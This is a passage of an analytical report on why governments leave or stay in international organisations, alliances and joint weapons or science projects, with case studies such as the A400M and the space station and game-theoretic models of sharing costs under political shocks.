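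Leaders may have domestic reasons to leave in any case. In four survey experiments during the first Trump administration, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that Democrats tended to oppose withdrawals and Republicans to support them. Telling people that an exit served the national interest made them more likely to favour it. These experiments measure what American voters will accept, which is only one influence on a president's decisions.

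Weyrauch examined why most outliers stay. He studied democracies from 1965 to 2014 and treated a country as having an incentive to leave if its UN voting record was more than one standard deviation from the other members' average. He used party manifestos to estimate how far the parties in each cabinet disagreed about international cooperation.

Coalition governments were no more likely to leave than single-party ones, and the number of parties made no difference. Disagreement among the ministers responsible for foreign and economic affairs seemed to make exit less likely when the country had an incentive to leave, presumably because one side could block it. It seemed to make exit more likely when the country had no such incentive, and Weyrauch suggests that in those cases a party with extreme views got its way on an issue the public was not following.

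If this holds up, the two explanations complement each other, because a poor fit with the other members gives a country a reason to leave and the cabinet determines whether the country acts on it. Exits by countries without such a reason are closer to the purely domestic explanation.

Austria's near-withdrawal from CERN in 2009 loosely fits both parts of the finding. The minister who announced the exit and the chancellor who stopped it came from different parties in the governing coalition.

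The result is fragile, though. Weyrauch's paper is a conference draft, and only one of his six measures of division within the government showed this pattern. If division had no effect and the six tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time.

### When several members leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have become more cautious about contagion. In 2019 they identified it as one of the two main factors, but in their 2026 brief they write that the vast majority of exits are isolated. The two statements are compatible because the risk of any one exit is tiny. Even if one departure tripled the risk of another, that risk would still be small, and most departures would happen alone.

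Weyrauch also finds that a country is much more likely to leave an organisation in a year when many members do. But he describes his measure as the total number of exits that year. If that total includes the country's own exit, part of the relationship is automatic.

According to the brief, powerful members are an exception, and their departure does make others more likely to follow. This can take many years, as it did at the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The United States announced its exit in 1995, taking away a quarter of the budget. UNIDO cut staff and reorganised, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries followed by 2017, including Denmark.

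The payoff view can explain why other members follow a large contributor out. Those who remain must pay more or accept less, so a division of costs that once satisfied everyone may no longer do so. But the countries that followed Britain included Greece and Portugal, which had both just been through debt crises. A shared recession could produce the same sequence of exits even if no member cared what the others did.

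Clusters of withdrawals more often consist of one country leaving several organisations, as the domestic view predicts. After passing an austerity budget in the early 2010s, Canada left the UN's tourism organisation, a body for the tropical timber trade and the bureau that oversees world's fairs. The American memorandum of January 2026 follows this pattern on a larger scale.

The Soviet bloc is the closest thing to a blocking coalition in the data. Between 1949 and 1952, the Soviet Union and seven other communist states left bodies such as the World Health Organization and UNESCO, and formed their own regional organisations. It is unclear whether each of them expected to gain. Poland left the International Monetary Fund in 1950 under Soviet pressure and did not return until 1986.

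### Why so many come back

Countries rejoin organisations after about 40% of withdrawals, according to the 2024 study, or about half, according to the 2026 brief. Economically powerful states rejoined after 53 of 108 withdrawals. These figures could rise, because some countries that left recently have not had time to rejoin.

A high rate of return might seem to favour the domestic view, since a government that left in a crisis can come back when the crisis is over. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community when it was short of foreign currency and rejoined when its finances had improved. South Africa left the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s, as other members tried to punish it for apartheid. It returned in 1993 as apartheid was ending, although the organisation had not reformed to win it back.

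But other countries returned because the terms had changed. The Netherlands left the whaling commission in 1959 in a dispute over quotas and came back in 1962 after reforms, then left in 1970 and returned in 1977. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how many returning members came back to a reformed organisation. The 2024 study gives examples of both kinds of return but does not separate them in its count of powerful states that came back.

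Some governments may have overestimated their alternatives to membership. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025) that leaving makes a country look less reliable to investors and other governments. A member that discovers this damage to its reputation only after leaving may want to return on the old terms, even though nothing has changed at home. Returning on the old terms, listed as a sign of a domestic shock in the table of rival predictions, is therefore not conclusive evidence of one.

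Former members can also rejoin a treaty body more easily than a construction project. An organisation that holds meetings and sets standards can give a former member its seat back, but a consortium that has frozen the design and assigned work such as the wing to someone else has much less to offer. Britain was out of Airbus for almost ten years and came back for the next aircraft, while France never rejoined the Eurofighter.

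### Broken alliances

Alliances resemble consortia in that each member depends on what a few particular partners do. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 bilateral alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. A member broke the agreement in 34% of them, and the members replaced it with a new one in 25%. Another 16% lapsed after serving their purpose, and 11% ended because an outside power conquered a member. Most of the remaining 14% were presumably still in force when the data ended.

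Earlier researchers looked for changes in the few years around an alliance's end. Leeds and Savun instead compared later conditions with those on the day of signing. They reasoned that both governments must have found the alliance worthwhile at the start, so something must have changed since. This approach can pick up slow changes, such as an ally growing a little stronger every year until it no longer needs help.

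They found that four changes made an early end more likely:

- a member became much stronger or much weaker;
- the outside threat declined;
- a member formed a new alliance with someone else;
- a member's internal political system changed.

The first three support the payoff view, because they change what the alliance is worth or what a member can get elsewhere. A new ally is the closest measure of an outside option in any of these studies, but this evidence is not conclusive, because a government that has already decided to leave may look for a new partner first. The fourth supports the domestic view, but it refers to a change in how a country makes policy, such as a move from monarchy to republic, which is much bigger than an ordinary election.

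*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined smaller political changes, in which a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. The study covered alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. It found that in non-democracies such a change was associated with breaking the alliance early, while in democracies it had no effect.

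This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the domestic view, in which a new government abandons its predecessor's commitments. Elections in democracies regularly bring new groups to power, but on average the alliances survive. Leeds and Savun also found some evidence that democracies break their alliances less often in general.

This result may not apply to spending, however. An alliance can go years without requiring anything expensive, whereas a consortium needs money in every budget. A new government that would never renounce a treaty may still cut a payment, and the alliance data would not include that cut.

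### Leaving a war

Countries that send troops to a joint war must repeatedly decide whether to accept more deaths and expense. In 2004, one country left Iraq because of domestic politics and another because of events in the field. Spain's Socialists won the March election after promising to bring the troops home, and withdrew them within weeks. The Philippines left in July, a few weeks ahead of schedule, after kidnappers threatened to kill a Filipino truck driver. The president who withdrew the troops, Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, had also sent them and had just won an election.

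Patrick Mello's *Paths towards Coalition Defection* (2020) compares leaders of the democracies in the Iraq War coalition. A change of leader led to early withdrawal only when the new leader was on the left and no election was approaching. Casualties and the size of a country's commitment mattered more than earlier research had assumed. Many leaders withdrew troops they had sent themselves, at times when they faced no election.

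Spain, the famous case, is therefore not typical. Casualties are roughly like a cost overrun, because they make the joint effort a heavier burden than the members expected. Mello's findings fit the payoff view in that respect, but casualties also turn voters against a war, so the two explanations overlap here too.

The Dutch withdrawal from the Afghan province of Uruzgan points to another difference between organisations and consortia, which is whether participation continues by default. In Weyrauch's study, a divided cabinet tends to keep an outlier in an organisation, because membership lasts until somebody ends it. A military mandate expires unless somebody renews it, so a similar division led the Dutch to withdraw. Their coalition government collapsed in February 2010 because its parties could not agree on extending the mission, and the troops began to leave that August.

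CERN membership continues by default, but some consortia depend on agreements that expire. The ITER design agreement expired in 1998, and the contracts for the Franco-German fighter were due to run out in 2026. A government could leave either of these projects by not renewing, without ever deciding to withdraw.

### Whether the organisation survives

The 2024 study examines what happens to an organisation after a member leaves. It covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An organisation counts as dead if it closed its secretariat, stopped meeting for ten years or fell below three members, but not if it merged with another or had a successor.

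Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used a Cox model, which estimates how much an event multiplies the risk of death at any given age. A coefficient of β means the risk is multiplied by e^β. The table shows these multipliers with their 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values that the data reasonably allow. The first three rows refer to the year after the withdrawal.

| Event or feature | Coefficient | Risk of death multiplied by | Plausible range |
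|---|---|---|---|
| Any member withdraws | 0.455 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member that withdraws | 0.264 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member withdraws | 1.664 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
| The body is technical or scientific, not economic | −0.755 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

The published paper concludes that the average withdrawal does not increase an organisation's risk of death, but its estimates are too imprecise to support this, since they are also compatible with a sixfold increase. Deaths and withdrawals are both rare, so they seldom coincide. The organisation later died after about 13% of withdrawals, and only 7% of deaths came after a withdrawal. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, argued that mass departures are dangerous, but the published estimates are too imprecise to support that either.

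A founding member's exit seems to hasten an organisation's end, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. The exit may also be a symptom of the organisation's decline. For example, the International Tin Council existed to keep tin prices up, but in the early 1980s new technology was reducing demand for tin. Two of its founders, the United States and Brazil, declined to sign the next agreement in 1982, and the council ended in 1990. Low tin prices would probably have ended it even if both countries had stayed.

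Surprisingly, the departure of an economically powerful member is associated with an organisation's survival. A member counts as powerful if its economy is among the top 20% or the three largest in the organisation. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, 44 survived and five died. The study suggests that the remaining members reform or unite, or that the powerful member returns.

This finding rests on a coefficient of about −37, which would reduce an organisation's risk of death practically to zero. A coefficient that large usually means that no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit, so the model had no such deaths on which to base an estimate. It is therefore weak evidence that losing a rich member is good for an organisation. Australia, which produced 30% of the world's bauxite (aluminium ore), announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite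 Association, and the association ceased to exist before the decade ended.

The two findings are hard to apply together to a technology consortium, because the biggest contributors are usually founders as well. In a project with three members, every member is among its three largest economies, so any founder that leaves is also a powerful state. The study excludes two organisations that had five or fewer members and died after recent withdrawals, because in a body that small a withdrawal can itself end the organisation. By the study's definition, Airbus would have died in 1969, when Britain's departure left only France and West Germany to build the A300B.

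## Why most cost disputes end in new terms and not in departure

Governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave an international organisation. A project with a half-built machine is harder to leave than a body that holds meetings. By the time a cost dispute breaks out, the members have usually spent money that they can't get back, and they may owe more if they cancel, so even a member that regrets having joined has reason to stay.

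### What is left to pay

Suppose a member agreed to pay 30 towards a machine that is worth 45 to it. A substitute that does the same job costs 38. After the member has paid 15, the project runs over budget and the member's total share rises to 42. If it were joining today, it would choose the substitute, which is 4 cheaper. But it has only 27 left to pay, while the substitute would still cost 38.

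| The member's position | Cost of finishing | Cost of leaving and buying the substitute | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has spent nothing | 42 | 38 | Buy the substitute |
| It has spent 15 | 27 | 38 | Finish |
| It has spent 15 and would owe a cancellation charge of 4 | 27 | 42 | Finish |
| It has spent 15 and would get it all back | 27 | 23 | Leave |

Let r be what the member still has to pay, p the price of the substitute, f the cancellation charge and g the refund. Finishing is cheaper than switching if

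r < p + f − g

The 15 already spent matters only because it has reduced r, the amount left to spend. A government commits the sunk-cost fallacy if it finishes because it can't bear to have wasted 15, but not if it finishes because only 27 remains. Its minister may defend the decision in the same way in either case.

A deal is usually still possible because a member that has already spent money will accept a higher total cost than it would have at signing. In this example, the member would have paid at most 38 at signing. With 15 already spent and an exit charge of 4, it would pay up to 42 more before leaving became cheaper, for a total of 57. An overrun that would have emptied the core at the start may therefore leave plenty of room for agreement halfway through. The member's partners can also exploit it more easily, because they know it will tolerate a lot before leaving.

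By the same arithmetic, a member may stay after a political shock. If a new government thinks the machine is worth only 30, it will not buy a substitute for 38. It will finish, because paying 27 for something worth 30 is better than paying 4 to cancel and getting nothing. Cancelling is better only if the government values the machine at less than 23, about half the original figure.

This argument assumes that the member can pay the remaining 27 when it is due. A member whose parliament will approve only 10 this year may still default, so members often renegotiate payment dates as well as the amount. Not all past spending ties a member to the project, either. For example, what French engineers learned on the joint fighter lowered p as well as r.

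### Notice periods and exit clauses

A notice period gives members time to bargain before an exit takes effect, and the departing government time to change its mind or lose an election. The United States withdrew its 2018 notice to the Universal Postal Union after members agreed to new terms, and its 2020 notice to the World Health Organization after a change of government.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that founders write a right to leave into a treaty because weaker states demand it as insurance. In their model, membership is at first worth θ to a weak state. A dominant bloc can then vote through a change that shifts x in value from the weak state to the bloc, leaving the weak state with θ − x. If the weak state can't leave, the bloc can push x above θ, and a weak state that foresees this won't join. If it can leave freely, the bloc has to hold x to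 θ or less to keep it as a member.

"Weak" here includes rich countries with unusual preferences, because other members can outvote them too. The argument fits the evidence from organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, where exit clauses are more common if members decide by majority or weighted vote than if every member has a veto. This is a correlation, and organisations that vote by majority may differ from the rest in other ways.

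In the model, no member has to threaten to leave, because the bloc knows how much it can demand before the weak state would go, and demands no more. Daßler and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that an unused exit clause has no effect. But the clause gives little protection even in the model, since the bloc can take all of θ and leave the weak state no better off than if it had never joined. It gives even less in a construction project. A member that would forfeit 15 by leaving will accept x as high as θ + 15, so an exit right without a refund protects a member less with each payment it makes.

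A right to leave also creates a risk for the other members, because one partner's defection often raises costs for the rest and can end a programme early (Hunter, Sanders and Cohen, 2016, *Designing and Managing Successful International Joint Development Programs*). One compromise is to sign a separate agreement for each phase, so that members can leave between phases. The partners in MEADS, an air-defence system, developed it together but chose not to procure it because the results had disappointed them.

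### The A400M: higher prices and fewer aircraft

In May 2003, seven governments ordered 180 A400M military transport aircraft from Airbus. Germany wanted 60, France 50, Spain 27, Britain 25, Turkey 10, and Belgium and Luxembourg 8 between them. One contract covered development and production, at about €20 billion. Auban, Reiner and Gautier (2012), in *Rapport d'information sur le suivi de l'A400M*, a French Senate report, explain that the governments hoped this would end overruns and delays. The contract imposed heavy penalties if Airbus delivered late or a government dropped out.

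The A400M contract let governments leave and recover their payments if the first flight was more than 14 months late, according to Bruxelles2's *The Airbus A400M* (2009). Airbus had scheduled that flight for January 2008 but still had not made it by April 2009, when the option opened. The governments chose not to use it. Instead, at France's suggestion, they declared a moratorium from 1 April to the end of July, as a ministerial reply to the French National Assembly records, and examined the programme.

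In the formula, g was large and f was zero, which should have made leaving attractive, but France stayed because the substitute was more expensive. Masseret and Gautier (2009), in *Conditions financières et industrielles de mise en œuvre du programme A400 M*, estimated that 50 A400Ms would cost France €8 billion. Around a hundred smaller American C-130Js and a few large C-17s, with similar capacity, would cost about €12 billion and take years to arrive. The two senators wanted to save the programme, and their estimate depends on France needing two C-130Js for every A400M. Still, on their figures, the A400M's price could have risen by half before the American aircraft became cheaper.

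Britain and Germany could take a harder line. Britain already had 24 C-130Js and six C-17s, and in January 2009 its defence secretary, John Hutton, told Parliament that a delay of three to four years was unacceptable. Germany could keep its old transports flying until at least 2015, and it refused to waive compensation or reopen the contract. France, whose fleet was wearing out, was the one that offered to give up some of its penalties. This fits the payoff view, in which governments with weaker alternatives should give ground first.

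The A400M's cost overrun came to €6.2 billion. DW's *A400M woes* (2010) reported that in February 2010 the governments refused to contribute more than €3.5 billion, and in March they settled on that figure with Airbus's parent company, EADS. EADS (2010) announced that the governments would pay €2 billion more for the aircraft and provide another €1.5 billion in return for a share of future export sales. They also agreed to pay some instalments earlier and to waive damages for the delay, which Auban and colleagues put at €1.2 billion. EADS took on the other €4.2 billion of the overrun.

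Domestic politics shaped the form of the deal. The German government objected to anything that looked like state aid, so the negotiators called the €1.5 billion an "export levy facility", according to Bruxelles2's *The A400M comes out of the tunnel* (2010). In Putnam's terms, the new label helped bring the same money within the German win-set.

Budgets also explain how each government absorbed its share. The price of each aircraft rose by €11 million, or about 10%. Germany and Britain each cut their firm orders by 12%, Germany from 60 to 53 and Britain from 25 to 22, by turning the rest into options. Germany's 53 aircraft then cost about as much as 58 would have at the old price, and Britain's 22 about as much as 24, so the agreed increase did not push either country above its original bill. *The end of the ordeal for the A400M* (Bruxelles2, 2011) reports that the German defence ministry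 made the same point. France and Spain kept their full orders but spread the last deliveries, and so the payments, over more years.

Britain seems to have made its cut to stay within a budget ceiling. FlightGlobal reported that a parliamentary committee found the cut, together with a wider £607 million increase in the cost of the British programme, had raised the cost of each aircraft by 46%.

One buyer, South Africa, did leave. It had become an industrial partner in 2005 and ordered eight aircraft, but its government cancelled the order in November 2009, saying that the cost had risen from 17 billion rand to about 40 billion. Airbus denied that the price had gone up. *Govt cancels multibillion-rand Airbus contract* (Mail & Guardian, 2009) reported that South Africa would get back the 2.9 billion rand it had paid and owe no penalties. Fin24 reported the refund only in 2011, two years later,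 so even leaving without penalties tied up money for a while.

South Africa cancelled during a recession, which fits the domestic view. But five ministries had reviewed the contract first, according to SAnews' *Govt cancels Airbus purchase* (2009), so the decision was not one department protecting its own budget. The seven European governments also had a right to their money back, but they had more to lose than South Africa by using it, because a collapse would have hurt a company that employed their voters. DW's *Airplane rescue* (2010) reported that 10,000 jobs were at stake.

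### The space station's one-vote survival

On 23 June 1993 the US House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against ending the American space station, a NASA project with Europe, Japan and Canada as partners. A year earlier the station had won by 237 to 181. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993) reported that lawmakers blamed the change on the previous year's election campaign, which had focused on the deficit, and on the arrival of 114 new members. The near-defeat is an unusually clear example of a domestic shock. Five days later the House voted 220 to 196 to keep the station's funding, a margin that AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) called unexpectedly wide.

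The record from that June shows little sign that the foreign partners saved the station, as advocates of international projects sometimes say. The newspaper's account of the first debate mentions jobs, the deficit and America's frontier spirit, but no obligations to partners. AIP's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993) quotes nine members from the second debate, and none of them mentions Europe, Japan or Canada. The quotations are selected, so other members may have mentioned the partners, and the White House may have raised them in private. Vice-President Al Gore lobbied representatives in person, and NASA's administrator made more than 100 calls in 36 hours.

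A comparison with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, seems to support the claim better. The collider had attracted little foreign money. The House voted 280 to 150 to end it in the same week (AIP, *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station*, 1993), and Congress cancelled it that autumn. But the station also had contractors in more states, and this comparison alone can't separate the effect of those contractors from the effect of foreign money.

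The claim is stronger for Russia, which joined after the votes of June 1993. A year later the House voted 278 to 155 to keep the station. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) names the agreement with Russia as a key factor, along with a redesign and lower costs. By 1998, however, Tim Roemer, who led the attempts to end the station, was using Russia as an argument against it. He complained of a partner that needed a $22 billion bailout, according to Government Executive's *Space station survives House vote* (1998). The House voted against him, 323 to 109. If Russia's participation had been the main reason for supporting the station, Russia's financial trouble should have reduced that support, but the margin was wider than in 1994.

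Money already committed better explains that growing support, though it can't explain why the station was nearly cancelled in 1993. Congress had by then appropriated about $9 billion, and the bill authorised another $12.7 billion over seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funding for Space Station*. Much of the money spent had gone on designs that NASA later changed, so it had reduced the remaining cost by far less than $9 billion, but each later year of construction did reduce that cost.

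Cancellation charges also reduced the immediate savings from ending the station. Its budget for the next year was $2.1 billion, but the amendment that failed on 28 June would have left $1.2 billion of that to pay for closing it down, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported, so Congress would have saved only $0.9 billion in the first year. A similar Senate amendment allowed $500 million for shutdown costs and lost by 59 to 40, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate Kills Bid to Halt U.S.-Russia Space Station*. The gap between the two shutdown figures suggests that legislators were not sure what leaving would cost.

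In this case too, the dispute produced new terms. President Bill Clinton had ordered NASA to cut the space station's five-year cost from $14.4 billion to no more than $9 billion. Even NASA's cheapest design missed the target, but he went ahead anyway. Louis Stokes, whose subcommittee funded the station, said he would support it only if NASA changed how it managed the project. The partners had to accept a redesign caused by American budget politics.

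### Canada votes against the F-35 and keeps paying

The United States developed the F-35 fighter with money from allied governments. Canada joined the program in the 1990s as an "informed partner". *Capturing Fortress Europe* (Kapstein 2005) explains that this rank gave Canada almost no say over the design but let its firms compete for work. In 2010 Stephen Harper's Conservative government announced that it would buy 65 of the aircraft. Justin Trudeau's Liberals promised in the 2015 election campaign not to buy the F-35, and won a majority that October.

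Canada's new government dropped the purchase plan but went on paying the annual contribution that kept the country in the partnership. On the simplest version of the domestic view, Canada should have left at that point. The government opened a competition for a new fighter in 2019, chose the F-35 in 2022 and announced in January 2023 that it would buy 88 of them for about C$19 billion.

The payoff view can easily explain this. By 2021 Canada had paid roughly US$600 million since joining, and its firms had won contracts worth about US$2 billion. Membership was therefore worth the money if the government valued a dollar of contracts at 30 cents or more, even without counting the right to buy the aircraft on a partner's terms. The government also had good reason to keep that right while it was unsure which fighter it would buy.

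Kapstein, writing ten years before the election, argued that the Pentagon had designed the partnership to produce this result. It wanted to sell aircraft abroad, so it gave foreign firms work that would lead them to lobby for the programme in their own countries. In an earlier example, Norway's parliament threatened in April 2004 to abandon the F-35 because Norwegian firms had won too little work, but Norway stayed and later bought the aircraft.

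Canada stayed in the partnership partly because Trudeau's election promise was not to buy the aircraft, and he could keep that promise for years without leaving. If the consortium had required every member to take delivery, he would have had to choose between his promise and membership in 2015. The political shock still delayed Canada by several years, so it flew its old fighters for longer. The 2023 decision did not settle the matter, and in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, Mark Carney's government ordered a review of the purchase.

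### Threats and allies

Two of these three projects were military and brought together members of NATO. *When Collaboration Works* (DeVore and Stai 2019) argues that an alliance helps hold such projects together. Big arms projects last for decades, and at some point generals, company managers or other powerful people at home will decide that cooperation no longer suits them. A shared threat gives a government the strong reason it needs to overrule them. Allies also gain more from a joint weapon, because their forces can operate together, and they worry less that a partner will cut off supplies.

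This argument links the two explanations. The opposition comes from inside the country, as in the domestic explanation, but the government overcomes it because the alliance has made the project more valuable. The argument is also consistent with the finding that governments are more likely to break an alliance once the outside threat has declined.

Kapstein casts doubt on the point about forces operating together. Allies don't need a joint fighter for that, because two air forces can cooperate with different aircraft if their radars and radios are compatible. The French cases are a bigger problem for the argument. France left the Eurofighter in 1985, when all five partners faced the Soviet Union, and the Franco-German fighter collapsed in 2026 while both countries were rearming. A shared threat makes governments want better weapons soon, and a country with a capable manufacturer may decide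 that it will get them sooner alone. The argument is probably strongest for countries like Canada and Norway, which have no fighter of their own as an alternative.

### Counting the shocks that nobody remembers

On 23 June 1993, the US House came within one vote of cancelling the space station. If it had done so and the Senate had agreed, the station would now be a standard example of a government abandoning its partners for domestic reasons. Because the US stayed, people who study departures have no reason to look at the case, and this omission distorts their findings.

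Suppose a researcher has complete records for 1,000 years of membership, counting each member's years separately. In 250 of those years the member had a budget crisis or a change of government, and eight exits followed. In the other 750 years there were two exits. Someone who studied only the ten exits would find a shock behind eight of them and conclude that shocks drive members out, but would miss the 242 shocks that led to no exit. In this invented example, a shock makes an exit 12 times more likely, yet the member still stays about 97% of the time.

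Seven of the A400M's eight early partners accepted the aircraft's delay and paid more, while South Africa left. Studying only South Africa would also overstate how often delays and higher costs make buyers leave.

The large studies of withdrawals avoid this problem because they include the years in which nobody left, but accounts of single projects, such as the American exits from ITER or the French exits from joint fighters, do not. A better method would start from the shocks. A researcher could, for example, list every change of government in the F-35's partner countries since 2001 and record what each new government did about the programme. The list would also need to include damage short of exit, such as a smaller order or a missed payment, because a shock that a project survives can still leave the other members with a larger bill.

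## Adding political shocks to the core

The table of costs for A, B and C has one figure for each group, so it can't show how an election might change them. A modeller can fix this by drawing up a table for each way events might turn out and giving each one a probability. In one table C's air force still wants the machine, and in another a new government has lost interest. Political shocks then become part of the payoff calculation, and founders can ask which divisions of the bill would survive them. Economists have developed several versions of this idea, mostly while studying wages, trade and pollution.

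### Objections before and after the news

*Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty* (Habis and Herings, 2011) divides time into two periods. In period 0, the players know which states of the world are possible but not which one will occur. In period 1, they learn the state and share what it offers. A plan for sharing therefore has to set each player's payoff in each state. The players can discuss a plan in period 0 but can't bind themselves to it, much like governments whose parliaments vote on funding every year.

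A division belongs to the weak sequential core if no group ever has a credible objection to it. The definition has three parts:

1. Once the state is known, a group can object if it could do better by itself in that state.
2. Before the state is known, a group can object if it could give all its members a better prospect, taking every state into account.
3. An objection is credible if no smaller group inside the objecting one would later have a credible objection to the new plan. A single player's objection is always credible.

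Habis and Herings prove that this is equivalent to two simpler tests. First, the division in every state must lie in the ordinary core for that state. Second, no group can improve all its members' prospects in advance by picking a core division of its own for each state.

In the first example, two players share a total of 1. There are two equally likely states, and in each a different player could get the whole 1 alone. Both players dislike risk, so they would like to promise each other half. But whoever turns out to be lucky does better by leaving, so the only stable outcome is that the lucky player takes everything. Members of a consortium have the same difficulty if they promise to help whichever of them runs into a budget crisis. A fund they pay into beforehand is more reliable.

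A second example has three players and two equally likely states. The only core division is 10, 130 and 10 in one state, and 130, 10 and 10 in the other. But the first two players can get 140 without the third in either state, so they can agree to take 70 each whichever state occurs, and neither risks getting only 10. They would keep that agreement because neither could get more than 50 alone. Each state therefore has a stable division, but no plan covering both states is stable, and founders who tested a treaty against one scenario at a time would miss that instability.

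The weak sequential core is never empty if the game in every state is convex, meaning that a player adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller group within it. The game between A, B and C is not convex, because C adds 25 to the savings by joining A but only 20 by joining A and B. The theorem therefore does not apply, and we have to check each proposal directly.

### C loses interest halfway

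Suppose the machine takes two years to build and costs 50 a year. It is worth 45 to C at signing, but its value to C has a 20% chance of falling to 15 after the first year. A and B want it in any case, and all three care only about average results. After the first year, every group has half its original cost left to pay, even if it breaks away. This assumption favors members who leave, since few would take half a machine with them. A and B could then finish without C for 40.

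Under the equal split, each member pays 16⅔ a year. If the machine's value to C falls to 15, C leaves rather than pay 16⅔, and A and B pay 20 each to finish. The equal split thus fails the first test, because it lies in the core only if C stays interested.

This exit is wasteful, although it would have been efficient at signing, when including C added 20 to the cost. Halfway through, only 10 of that is left to spend. A and B would accept any second payment from C above 10, and C would pay up to 15. The members could prevent the exit in several ways:

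| Arrangement | C pays in year 1 | C pays in year 2 if still interested | C pays in year 2 after losing interest | A and B together pay, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 0 (it leaves) | 68 |
| A and B keep a reserve of 1⅔ | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 15 | 67 |
| Lower share for C throughout | 15 | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Same share for C, but more of it in year 1 | 18⅓ | 15 | 15 | 66⅔ |

The reserve works because A and B spend it only when needed, and the 1⅔ they spend is less than the 6⅔ that C's exit would cost them. Permanently lowering C's share would also keep C in, but A and B would pay more on average than if they let C leave. The lower share is worth giving only if the chance of C losing interest is above 50%.

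A and B give up the least if they collect more from C in the first year. C then gains 5⅔ on average, instead of 6 under the equal split, but would still join. None of the last three arrangements gives any pair a reason to break away, before or after the news.

Collecting more at the start has the same result as a treaty that could force C to pay. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) describes models in which players can sign binding contracts in advance. In these models, if players care only about average payoffs, a contract is stable as long as no group could expect more on its own. The equal split meets this condition, so its stability depends on whether anybody can enforce it.

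A and B can't see what the machine is worth to C, so under the reserve C could falsely claim to have lost interest and save 1⅔. The payment schedule avoids this problem. A and B could reduce the risk by tying the reserve to a publicly visible event, such as a recession, but a change of military plans rarely shows up in statistics.

If the machine's value to C falls to 8, C should leave. Keeping C would cost A and B 42 in the second year, but they can finish without C for 40.

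Early payments suit a member that might stop valuing the machine, but a reserve to borrow from is better for one that can't pay this year. Suppose the machine is still worth 45 to C, but C's parliament approves only 8 for the second year. If A and B lend C the missing 8⅔, they pay 42 now and may get the 8⅔ back later. The loan is better for them than C's exit as long as the chance of repayment is above about 23%.

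### Terms that move only when they have to

Longer projects face many changes, and members can renegotiate after each one. The standard model of this comes from labour economics. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, Thomas and Worrall (1988) consider a firm that doesn't mind risk and a worker who does. Either can leave at any time for the open market, where the wage varies at random, and no court will enforce their agreement. Thomas and Worrall look for the best contract that neither side would ever have a reason to break.

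Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, give a general version. Let V be what the worker expects to get from now on by staying, and Π what the firm expects. In state s their outside options are worth χw(s) and χf(s), and leaving costs them Cw and Cf. The contract enforces itself if, at every date,

V ≥ χw(s) − Cw and Π ≥ χf(s) − Cf

Each state has a range of acceptable wages. The best such contract keeps last year's wage if it is within the range and otherwise moves it to the nearest end. The contract ends only if no wage would keep both sides in.

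A wage should fall only when the firm would otherwise leave, and rise only when the worker would. This rule follows from the worker's dislike of risk. Suppose a contract cuts the wage next year even though the firm would stay without the cut. The firm could instead pay a little less this year and a little more next year. The worker would accept a lower total in return for steadier pay, so the firm would save money and the worker would be no worse off. The original contract therefore can't have been the best one.

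Governments also like steady bills, so the rule might describe C's yearly share of a long project. The figures below treat each year separately, but in the full model the ends of the range also depend on what members expect in later years, so a member may accept a bad year if it expects better ones.

| Year | What has changed | Acceptable range for C's share | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 10 to 20 | 16⅔ |
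| 2 | A foreign supplier offers C a substitute for 14 | 10 to 14 | 14 |
| 3 | The offer lapses | 10 to 20 | 14 |
| 4 | A and B find a cheaper way to build without C | 15 to 20 | 15 |
| 5 | C gets a new offer at 12 | None | 0 (it leaves) |

In year 3, C is in the same circumstances as in year 1 but pays less, because nothing forces its share back up. An analyst who knew only the current costs could work out the range but not the share. The new offer in year 5 is only slightly better than the one in year 2, but it ends C's membership because A and B can no longer accept less than 15.

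The model fits the finding that cost disputes usually end in new terms. Quitting costs, such as the penalties in the A400M contract, widen the range and make both changes and exits rarer. But the evidence for the model is about wages, and Thomas and Worrall report that it is strongest when workers can leave but firms keep their word, whereas every member of a consortium can leave. Changing a share may also require votes in several parliaments, so actual terms probably stay fixed for longer than the rule implies and then change by more.

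### Paying to miss a year

A government in a budget crisis may not have time to renegotiate. Trade agreements deal with this through escape clauses, which let a government suspend a promise without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments agree to these clauses.

Their model has two identical countries that set trade barriers in each period. Political pressure for protection varies at random in both. Each government knows its own current pressure, but not the other's or what either will face in future. If the agreement has no escape clause and one violation ends it for good, a strong enough shock will eventually destroy it. With an escape clause, a government under pressure can protect its industry for one period, pay a penalty and return in good standing. The other government tolerates this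 because it may need the clause one day.

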